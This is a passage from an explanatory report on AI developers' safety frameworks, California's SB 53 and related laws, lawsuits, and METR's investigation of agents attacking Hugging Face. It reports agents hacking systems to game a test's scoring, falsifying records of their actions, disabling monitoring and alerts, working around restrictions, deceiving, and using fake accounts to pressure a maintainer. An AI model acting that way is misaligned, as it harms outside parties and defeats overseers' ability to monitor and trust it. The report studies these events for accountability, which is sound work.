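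A pause by one company might still do good if it persuaded others that the danger was real. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because there is a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its model would help amateurs make weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that halted everything on such evidence might appear to be raising a false alarm.

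The grey zone may be narrower for other dangers. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in one of its models, and within four weeks it concluded that the model had reached that level. It is much easier to test whether a model can break into a computer than whether it can help an amateur make a pathogen. Karnofsky's argument is therefore stronger against a general promise to pause than against one limited to abilities that companies can measure well.

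Critics were angrier about how people had understood the old promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke a promise that people had relied on when choosing their careers. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and that he had always expected drastic revisions. He had already acknowledged in the post that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Commenters also pointed out that he and Anthropic's leaders stood to make a lot of money if the company succeeded.

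One commenter pointed out that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky largely agrees about the facts. He does not believe that any frontier company will pause for long, on its own, because of a policy like this. He values the policies because staff work harder toward a target the company has announced and would be embarrassed to miss, so he prefers an achievable target to an impossible one. People who read the policy as a plan can accept this, but those who relied on it as a guarantee no longer have one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now think AI companies' safety commitments are worthless.

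GovAI first reacted negatively to the revision but later came to accept it. It prefers that Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause, rather than keeping it and falling behind or keeping it and later using the exception. GovAI had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But it worries that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing the kind of reports Anthropic has added. It also thinks Anthropic could have promised more that was within its own power, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

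Revising a commitment openly is clearly better than breaking it silently, because readers know which rules apply. But a company could also limit its freedom to revise by promising that a weaker rule will take effect only after 90 days, and never for a model it is already testing. Under such a promise, Anthropic could still have corrected its mistakes, critics would have had time to object, and the May 2025 change could not have loosened its obligations for Claude Opus 4. Outsiders would have reason to believe the promise because it would hamper a company that needed to react to a rival within days.

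By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development together with others, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support. The Future of Life Institute notes that the companies attached heavy conditions. Several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

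### Delays that companies accepted

Soon afterwards, OpenAI decided on its own to slow development of Astra, an upcoming model. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had informed the US government and would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its *Preparedness Framework* required. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking abilities.

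Less than two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*). OpenAI said it had used the time after the Hugging Face attack to better isolate its training systems and expand its monitoring. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful hacking.

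This is good evidence that a published threshold can affect a company's decisions at an inconvenient time. OpenAI named the threshold, slowed the model down and told its competitors it was doing so, when it could have kept quiet about an internal conclusion it had reached only the night before. But Astra came out only 27 days after the announcement, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much sooner it would otherwise have been released. And because the framework still set no safeguards for the critical level, OpenAI decided for itself when its protections were good enough.

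In September the company accepted a longer delay. On the 28th Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a finished or nearly finished product in a very competitive market, and its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not come out until November.

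It is harder to say which published promise OpenAI was keeping. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds mainly for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and not for how deceptive a model may be. Jain's "company standards" may be stricter than anything OpenAI had published. If so, OpenAI did more than its published documents required, but outsiders could not have predicted the decision and cannot count on a similar one next time. A deceptive model that goes beyond its instructions is also a poor product, so commercial and safety reasons partly favored the same decision.

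Anthropic slowed down too. Cotra notes that both companies reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the summer's incidents, and thinks they could do more of this. Only months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general duty to pause, although it had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The incidents probably mattered more than the wording of either company's policy. Each company also fell less far behind by slowing while its main rival did the same, which fits Anthropic's claim that a pause is easier to bear when others join in.

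Some kept promises attract little attention. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold at which its policy would have required such a report. The ASL-3 protections, despite the argument about insiders, also caused problems for users and staff. Filters that block weapons-related requests also block some innocent ones, and staff across the company had to deal with complaints, grant exemptions and keep the filters working on other companies' platforms. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without a policy very similar to the one it had.

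### What insiders report

Karnofsky describes how publishing a report on its ASL-3 safeguards affected discussions inside Anthropic. Staff who proposed loosening a safeguard were often told that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This could happen even if nobody outside the company read the report. He also thinks the old policy never made people sacrifice everything else to safety goals, whatever its text implied.

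Other insiders describe documents that were a poor guide to practice. The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings before the Hugging Face attack, which is hard to reconcile with the isolation that the company's framework described as its default. OpenAI's main answer was to pause training afterwards to strengthen isolation and network controls, which amounted to accepting that these had not been strong enough. The company emails behind the report suggest that some of its staff already thought so, but a reader of the framework could not have known this.

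David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company by early October. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, he called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson was unusually well placed to compare the reports with what the company did. But OpenAI's system cards could be accurate even if its culture is broken, and his criticism would be easier to assess if it identified false or misleading statements. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 only days before, which gives its reply some support but does not address a complaint about how the company treats people who raise concerns.

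People who leave a company in protest are not a representative sample of its staff, and people who stay and defend it, like Karnofsky, have their own motives for doing so. Testimony from either group is most convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests. Karnofsky's admission that he felt pressure to declare models safe is a good example, because it embarrasses the company he was defending.

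### Breaches that outsiders cannot see

Ranking companies by their broken promises would be a mistake, because those that promise little have little to break. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, so these companies have no published thresholds to miss. A company that breaks four of 40 precise promises has a worse record than one that keeps two vague promises, but it may well be much safer. Anthropic takes up so much of this history partly because it wrote down more than any other company, kept the old versions online and admitted to being three days late.

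Nobody knows what share of their promises companies keep. The known cases may not be representative, because watchdogs look for breaches and companies announce the delays that make them look responsible. Many promises have never been tested because no model has yet met the condition that would trigger them, and counting those as kept would be misleading.

In these cases, developers accepted delays of weeks, and once the loss of a planned release, when a danger was recent and visible. None of the cases shows a company stopping for many months because of a published threshold while its rivals carried on. Anthropic withdrew the clearest promise to do so before it was tested, so nobody can know whether the company would have kept it.

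Failures are hardest to see in practices that companies have never described. If a developer has no public rule about how it isolates a model during training, it can relax its private rule without breaking a promise. The public would find out only if an employee spoke up, something went wrong on someone else's computers, or an investigator had the right to ask.

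## What law and outside investigators add

Since January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework may also be breaking California law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires these developers to publish a framework and follow it, and lets the state's attorney general sue those that don't. It does not set a level of safety that models must reach.

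### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law applies to a company once it starts training one, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Most duties apply only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A smaller company with a frontier model must publish some basic facts about the model at release, report serious incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a framework.

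The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

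A large developer's framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it uses internally. It must also describe how the company stops outsiders and its own staff from altering or copying unreleased model weights. The law sets no minimum standard for this protection, so a company with weak security complies if it describes that security accurately. It can be sued if it provides less security than it promised.

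The company can also change its framework. It must review the text every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In 2025, Anthropic revised its standard for insiders eight days before a release. That revision would have met this rule, because Anthropic published the new wording with an explanation.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, so readers should be able to tell a security redaction from a commercial one. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator can later demand the missing text.

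SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it makes a banned statement, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or departs from its framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

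Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary. The definition of an incident is narrow. For example, the law does not require developers to report the theft of a model's weights unless it leads to death or injury, however dangerous the model.

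The state will rarely see a breach from outside, so SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

### New York and the European Union

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices matter beyond the state. New York has already followed California closely. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that cut the penalties and brought most of the text into line with California's SB 53.

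The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Meta declined to sign the code, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
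| Who has to write a framework | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations with over $500 million in revenue | Almost the same group | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Security of weights | Publish a description of how the company protects unreleased weights | Much the same | Set a security goal that names the attackers the defences should stop, and meet it |
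| Who sees what | The public sees the framework, with redactions the company must explain | Much the same | The EU's AI Office sees the full framework and model reports; the public gets summaries where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| False statements | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Banned | The AI Act penalises misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights |
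| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025; the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026 |

The European system is stricter about security, since it judges a company's defences by whether they can stop particular kinds of attacker. It is also the fullest version of tiered disclosure in law. But a European citizen may be able to read less than a Californian, and has to trust the AI Office to act on what it receives. New York will create an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which may give the state more capacity than California has to read frameworks critically.

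### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when the Midas Project, the group that tracks changes to safety policies, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the *Preparedness Framework*. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models at that level, in case the model acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

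OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the same documents, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

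The two sides also disagreed about whether OpenAI could rule out that the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal safety advisers. The Midas Project argued that this evidence was not enough, especially since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

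Even if OpenAI had always meant the sentence the way it now reads it, it handled the problem badly. SB 53 allowed it to amend the sentence before the release and publish its reasons, which would have taken very little effort. Instead, it explained the rule in a document that came out with the model, so outsiders had no chance to object before the rule mattered. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own plan and change it whenever they need to.

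The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, no regulator or court has publicly ruled on the complaint. A ruling would show developers whether an ambiguous sentence will be held against the company that wrote it. Until then, a company's lawyers can reasonably hope that the state will accept whichever reading the company prefers.

### An attack the law did not cover

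In July 2026, agents running on test versions of OpenAI's models spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face and reached five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. It then voluntarily disclosed the attack to the public. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's SB 53. Similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed within days did not trigger the law either.

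This is mostly because the threshold for harm is high. The attack injured nobody, and exposing a few datasets falls far short of a billion dollars of damage. A lawyer could argue that the attack fits the part of the definition that covers models deceiving their developer to get round its controls, but would then have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen it. It asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect their internal systems better throughout development. But its proposed definition of a serious incident covered only "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. A model that escaped and damaged a public website,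 or took over part of its developer's own network, would apparently not count.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the summer's incidents by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

Because private parties cannot sue under SB 53, the first lawsuit over the attack relied on other laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses the company of violating California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing other people's systems without permission. LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from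 hacking again. OpenAI told reporters the suit was "completely without merit".

LASST also cites a California law, in force since January, that bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and evidence that staff had seen warning signs before the attack would help. It may also have to show that it is entitled to sue, because the computer crime law gives the right to damages to the owners of the affected systems and data.

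### Voluntary statements and consumer protection law

A company can get into legal trouble for publishing a misleading safety promise, even if nobody required it to make one. The main federal law is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. Under the commission's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive too.

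The commission, or FTC, has used this law against claims about security. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of telling users that their calls had end-to-end encryption when Zoom held keys that could unlock them. No law had required Zoom to offer or advertise that kind of encryption. Zoom settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to an order requiring it to run a security programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can fine one that later violates such an order.

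An AI developer that falsely tells customers it encrypts its model weights is in a similar position to Zoom. Other promises are harder for the FTC to challenge. "We take security seriously" is probably too vague to mislead anyone. A promise to pause at some future threshold is deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it or hid how easily it could withdraw it. The FTC would also have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's safety framework.

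California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and the state can win without proving that any particular person relied on a false statement. Attorney General Rob Bonta invoked the law on 16 November when he sued OpenAI and its controlling nonprofit foundation. His suit also relies on *public nuisance*, a doctrine that lets the state stop conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

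In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. OpenAI may therefore have to defend in court descriptions of its safeguards that outsiders could never check.

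In its dealings with investigators, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI may have had reasons for leaving out the rest, and some of those incidents could have been trivial. But someone who had read everything OpenAI published would have known about only a third of the total.

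The investigators didn't get everything they wanted either. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and complains that OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it and would keep working with Bonta's office.

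Bonta is asking for court orders to change how OpenAI operates, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe about $265,000 between them, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting each misleading communication about a medical implant as a violation. An order restricting how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more to the company than the money.

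Florida's attorney general has also used the same kind of law, suing OpenAI and Altman for deceptive practices. He alleges that the company hid ChatGPT's risks while marketing it to the public, including children. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* also accuses them of suppressing internal safety warnings.

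The FTC began its own inquiry in the summer of 2026. In mid-October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models.

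The FTC can compel companies to answer its questions. Its chairman, who also helps lead the White House task force, could use that power to strengthen the September accord, or could go easier on companies whose cooperation the White House wants.

As of early December, no court has decided the California or LASST cases, and the FTC has announced no findings. Judges have yet to say how far a company's safety documents count as statements to consumers.

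### Anthropic reports its own incidents

A company deciding whether to publish an embarrassing incident will look at what happened to others that did. Anthropic is a good test case because in 2026 it reported a long series of incidents that SB 53 does not seem to have required it to report.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic blamed both the setup and the models, whose behaviour it judged misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did.

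A fifth case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. During a July test there, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute and Anthropic each published a detailed analysis in October, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic could not have kept this incident secret, because a government body had run the test.

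On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers a wider group of incidents. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

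Officials were more concerned. In July a small Claude model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little time. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. The White House task force also complained of delay after the visa application incident. Within weeks the FTC wanted Anthropic's executives to testify.

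The officials objected mainly to the delay, although Anthropic's lawyers could conclude from this that candour brings trouble. The objection was reasonable, because the police need to know quickly that a tip about a murder is false, even if nobody was harmed. A company that finds such an action two months later, while reviewing old tests, should tell the people affected at once and publish its analysis when it is ready. Anthropic's reports are good evidence that it was willing to disclose embarrassing facts, but the Philadelphia case is also evidence that it was not monitoring its models closely enough to find them in time.

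### Whether scrutiny rewards honesty

OpenAI's experience supports both the case for publishing and the case against it. In October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cited both in his lawsuit, according to Boone, and would have had less to quote if OpenAI had published neither.

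But OpenAI published both after receiving Bonta's subpoena, so the investigation had not stopped it from publishing. The lawsuit may have more effect, but it is too recent to tell.

SB 53 requires companies to publish something, so legal risk may make them vaguer rather than silent. A precise promise is easier to break, and after the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint every developer knows that outsiders will compare its framework with its releases. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published three months after that complaint, OpenAI wrote only that it "may" consult outside experts. The complaint may not have caused that wording, but any company has a reason to keep its promises modest in the document a court can enforce and to make ambitious ones elsewhere.

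A company takes a risk when it stays quiet about an incident that outsiders know about. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and could have announced it whether or not OpenAI did. When an incident stays inside the developer's network, there is no outside victim to report it, so a company that keeps quiet will often not be found out. Voluntary disclosure is least reliable for these incidents, which can still be important warnings. If the law required companies to report them, with a lower threshold than SB 53's, an honest company would no longer look worse than a secretive one just because it had published more.

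Regulators can also be more lenient with companies that report incidents promptly. American aviation regulators have taken this approach for decades. Pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and their reports help others fly more safely. An AI regulator could reduce penalties for companies that report incidents within days and increase penalties for those that conceal them. It would still need the power to act against the underlying conduct, because otherwise companies could avoid responsibility for recklessness by reporting it quickly.

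### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate it. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. One of them was Ajeya Cotra, who later argued for evidence transparency. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

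OpenAI gave the investigators far more than readers of its documents could see. They examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the *chains of thought* in which the models reason before acting, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not experiment on the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

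The investigators got better evidence because they persisted. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out in its drafts what the data might be missing, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a much larger set. METR estimated that it eventually had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. An auditor who accepted the first batch would have written a weaker report and might not have realized it.

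METR's findings changed the public account of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. It also found that about 700 agents took part. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two were involved. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

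In about 7% of the records METR assessed, agents had successfully falsified small parts of the account of their actions. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but auditors and monitoring systems both depend on the accuracy of these records.

OpenAI published its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* the same day. It drew partly on METR's work, so agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

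METR was open about what OpenAI had withheld. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report said so. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they know what it is claiming.

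The scope was a bigger limitation. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. They excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the damage spread, whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Less than three months later, Bonta's figure of more than 80 incidents suggested that it was part of one.

Unlike METR, Bonta could ask about every incident and publish his allegations without OpenAI's permission, but he received mostly redacted and public documents. METR saw the raw evidence because OpenAI wanted it to. Neither investigation gave the public an account that was both broad and well supported, and a lawsuit may take years to produce one.

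METR also admits that its reliance on good relationships with AI companies influenced some decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. It worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next serious incident. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

### What a credible auditor needs

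The companies in the September accord are due to sign contracts with auditors by 31 December. METR's experience at OpenAI suggests what to look for in those contracts.

An auditor needs to draw its own sample of records, because if the company selects them, the audit can show only that those records look acceptable. The auditor should also be able to follow leads beyond the original questions and interview staff without their managers present. It needs access during training and testing, not only before a release.

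An outside investigation also needs enough people with enough time. METR's three investigators had far more text than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to notice. Most of those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. An auditor should have a model from another developer check at least part of such work, and the company should agree in advance to let that model process its data under suitable security.

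Paying outside investigators is awkward even when the payment isn't cash. METR took no fee from OpenAI for its investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its estimate. That is a reasonable way to handle a huge amount of data, but it would be a strange way to fund an auditing industry. If companies pay their auditors, somebody else should choose the auditors. Since 2002, American law has required a listed company's auditor to answer to a committee of independent directors rather than to the managers whose accounts it checks. A regulator could go further by charging all large AI developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

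The auditor must be free to publish its conclusion even if the company dislikes it. The company can fairly ask to delay or redact security details, but it should not be able to remove the conclusion or the auditor's opinion on whether the redactions matter. METR was able to give such an opinion, but it had no general right to publish over OpenAI's objections.

The hardest part of auditing an AI company is deciding what standard to use. An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed rules that many people helped to write. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 would mostly compare a company's conduct with a framework the company wrote. A clean result would usefully show that the company had followed its framework, but the framework might still be inadequate. Cotra doubts that companies' claims about losing control of their models are precise enough to audit.

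In September, California's Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). One sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not audit a company's controls for compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that national and international standards were still developing and a separate Californian system could add to the confusion.

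The association is right that results from auditors working to different standards couldn't be compared. But the companies' own auditors are due to start two years before California's register has to exist, so somebody will have to write provisional standards. Whoever writes them could start with the rules companies have already published and ask an auditor to settle any unclear wording before a release. If OpenAI had asked an auditor before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex whether the model needed the extra safeguards, there would still have been time to add them.
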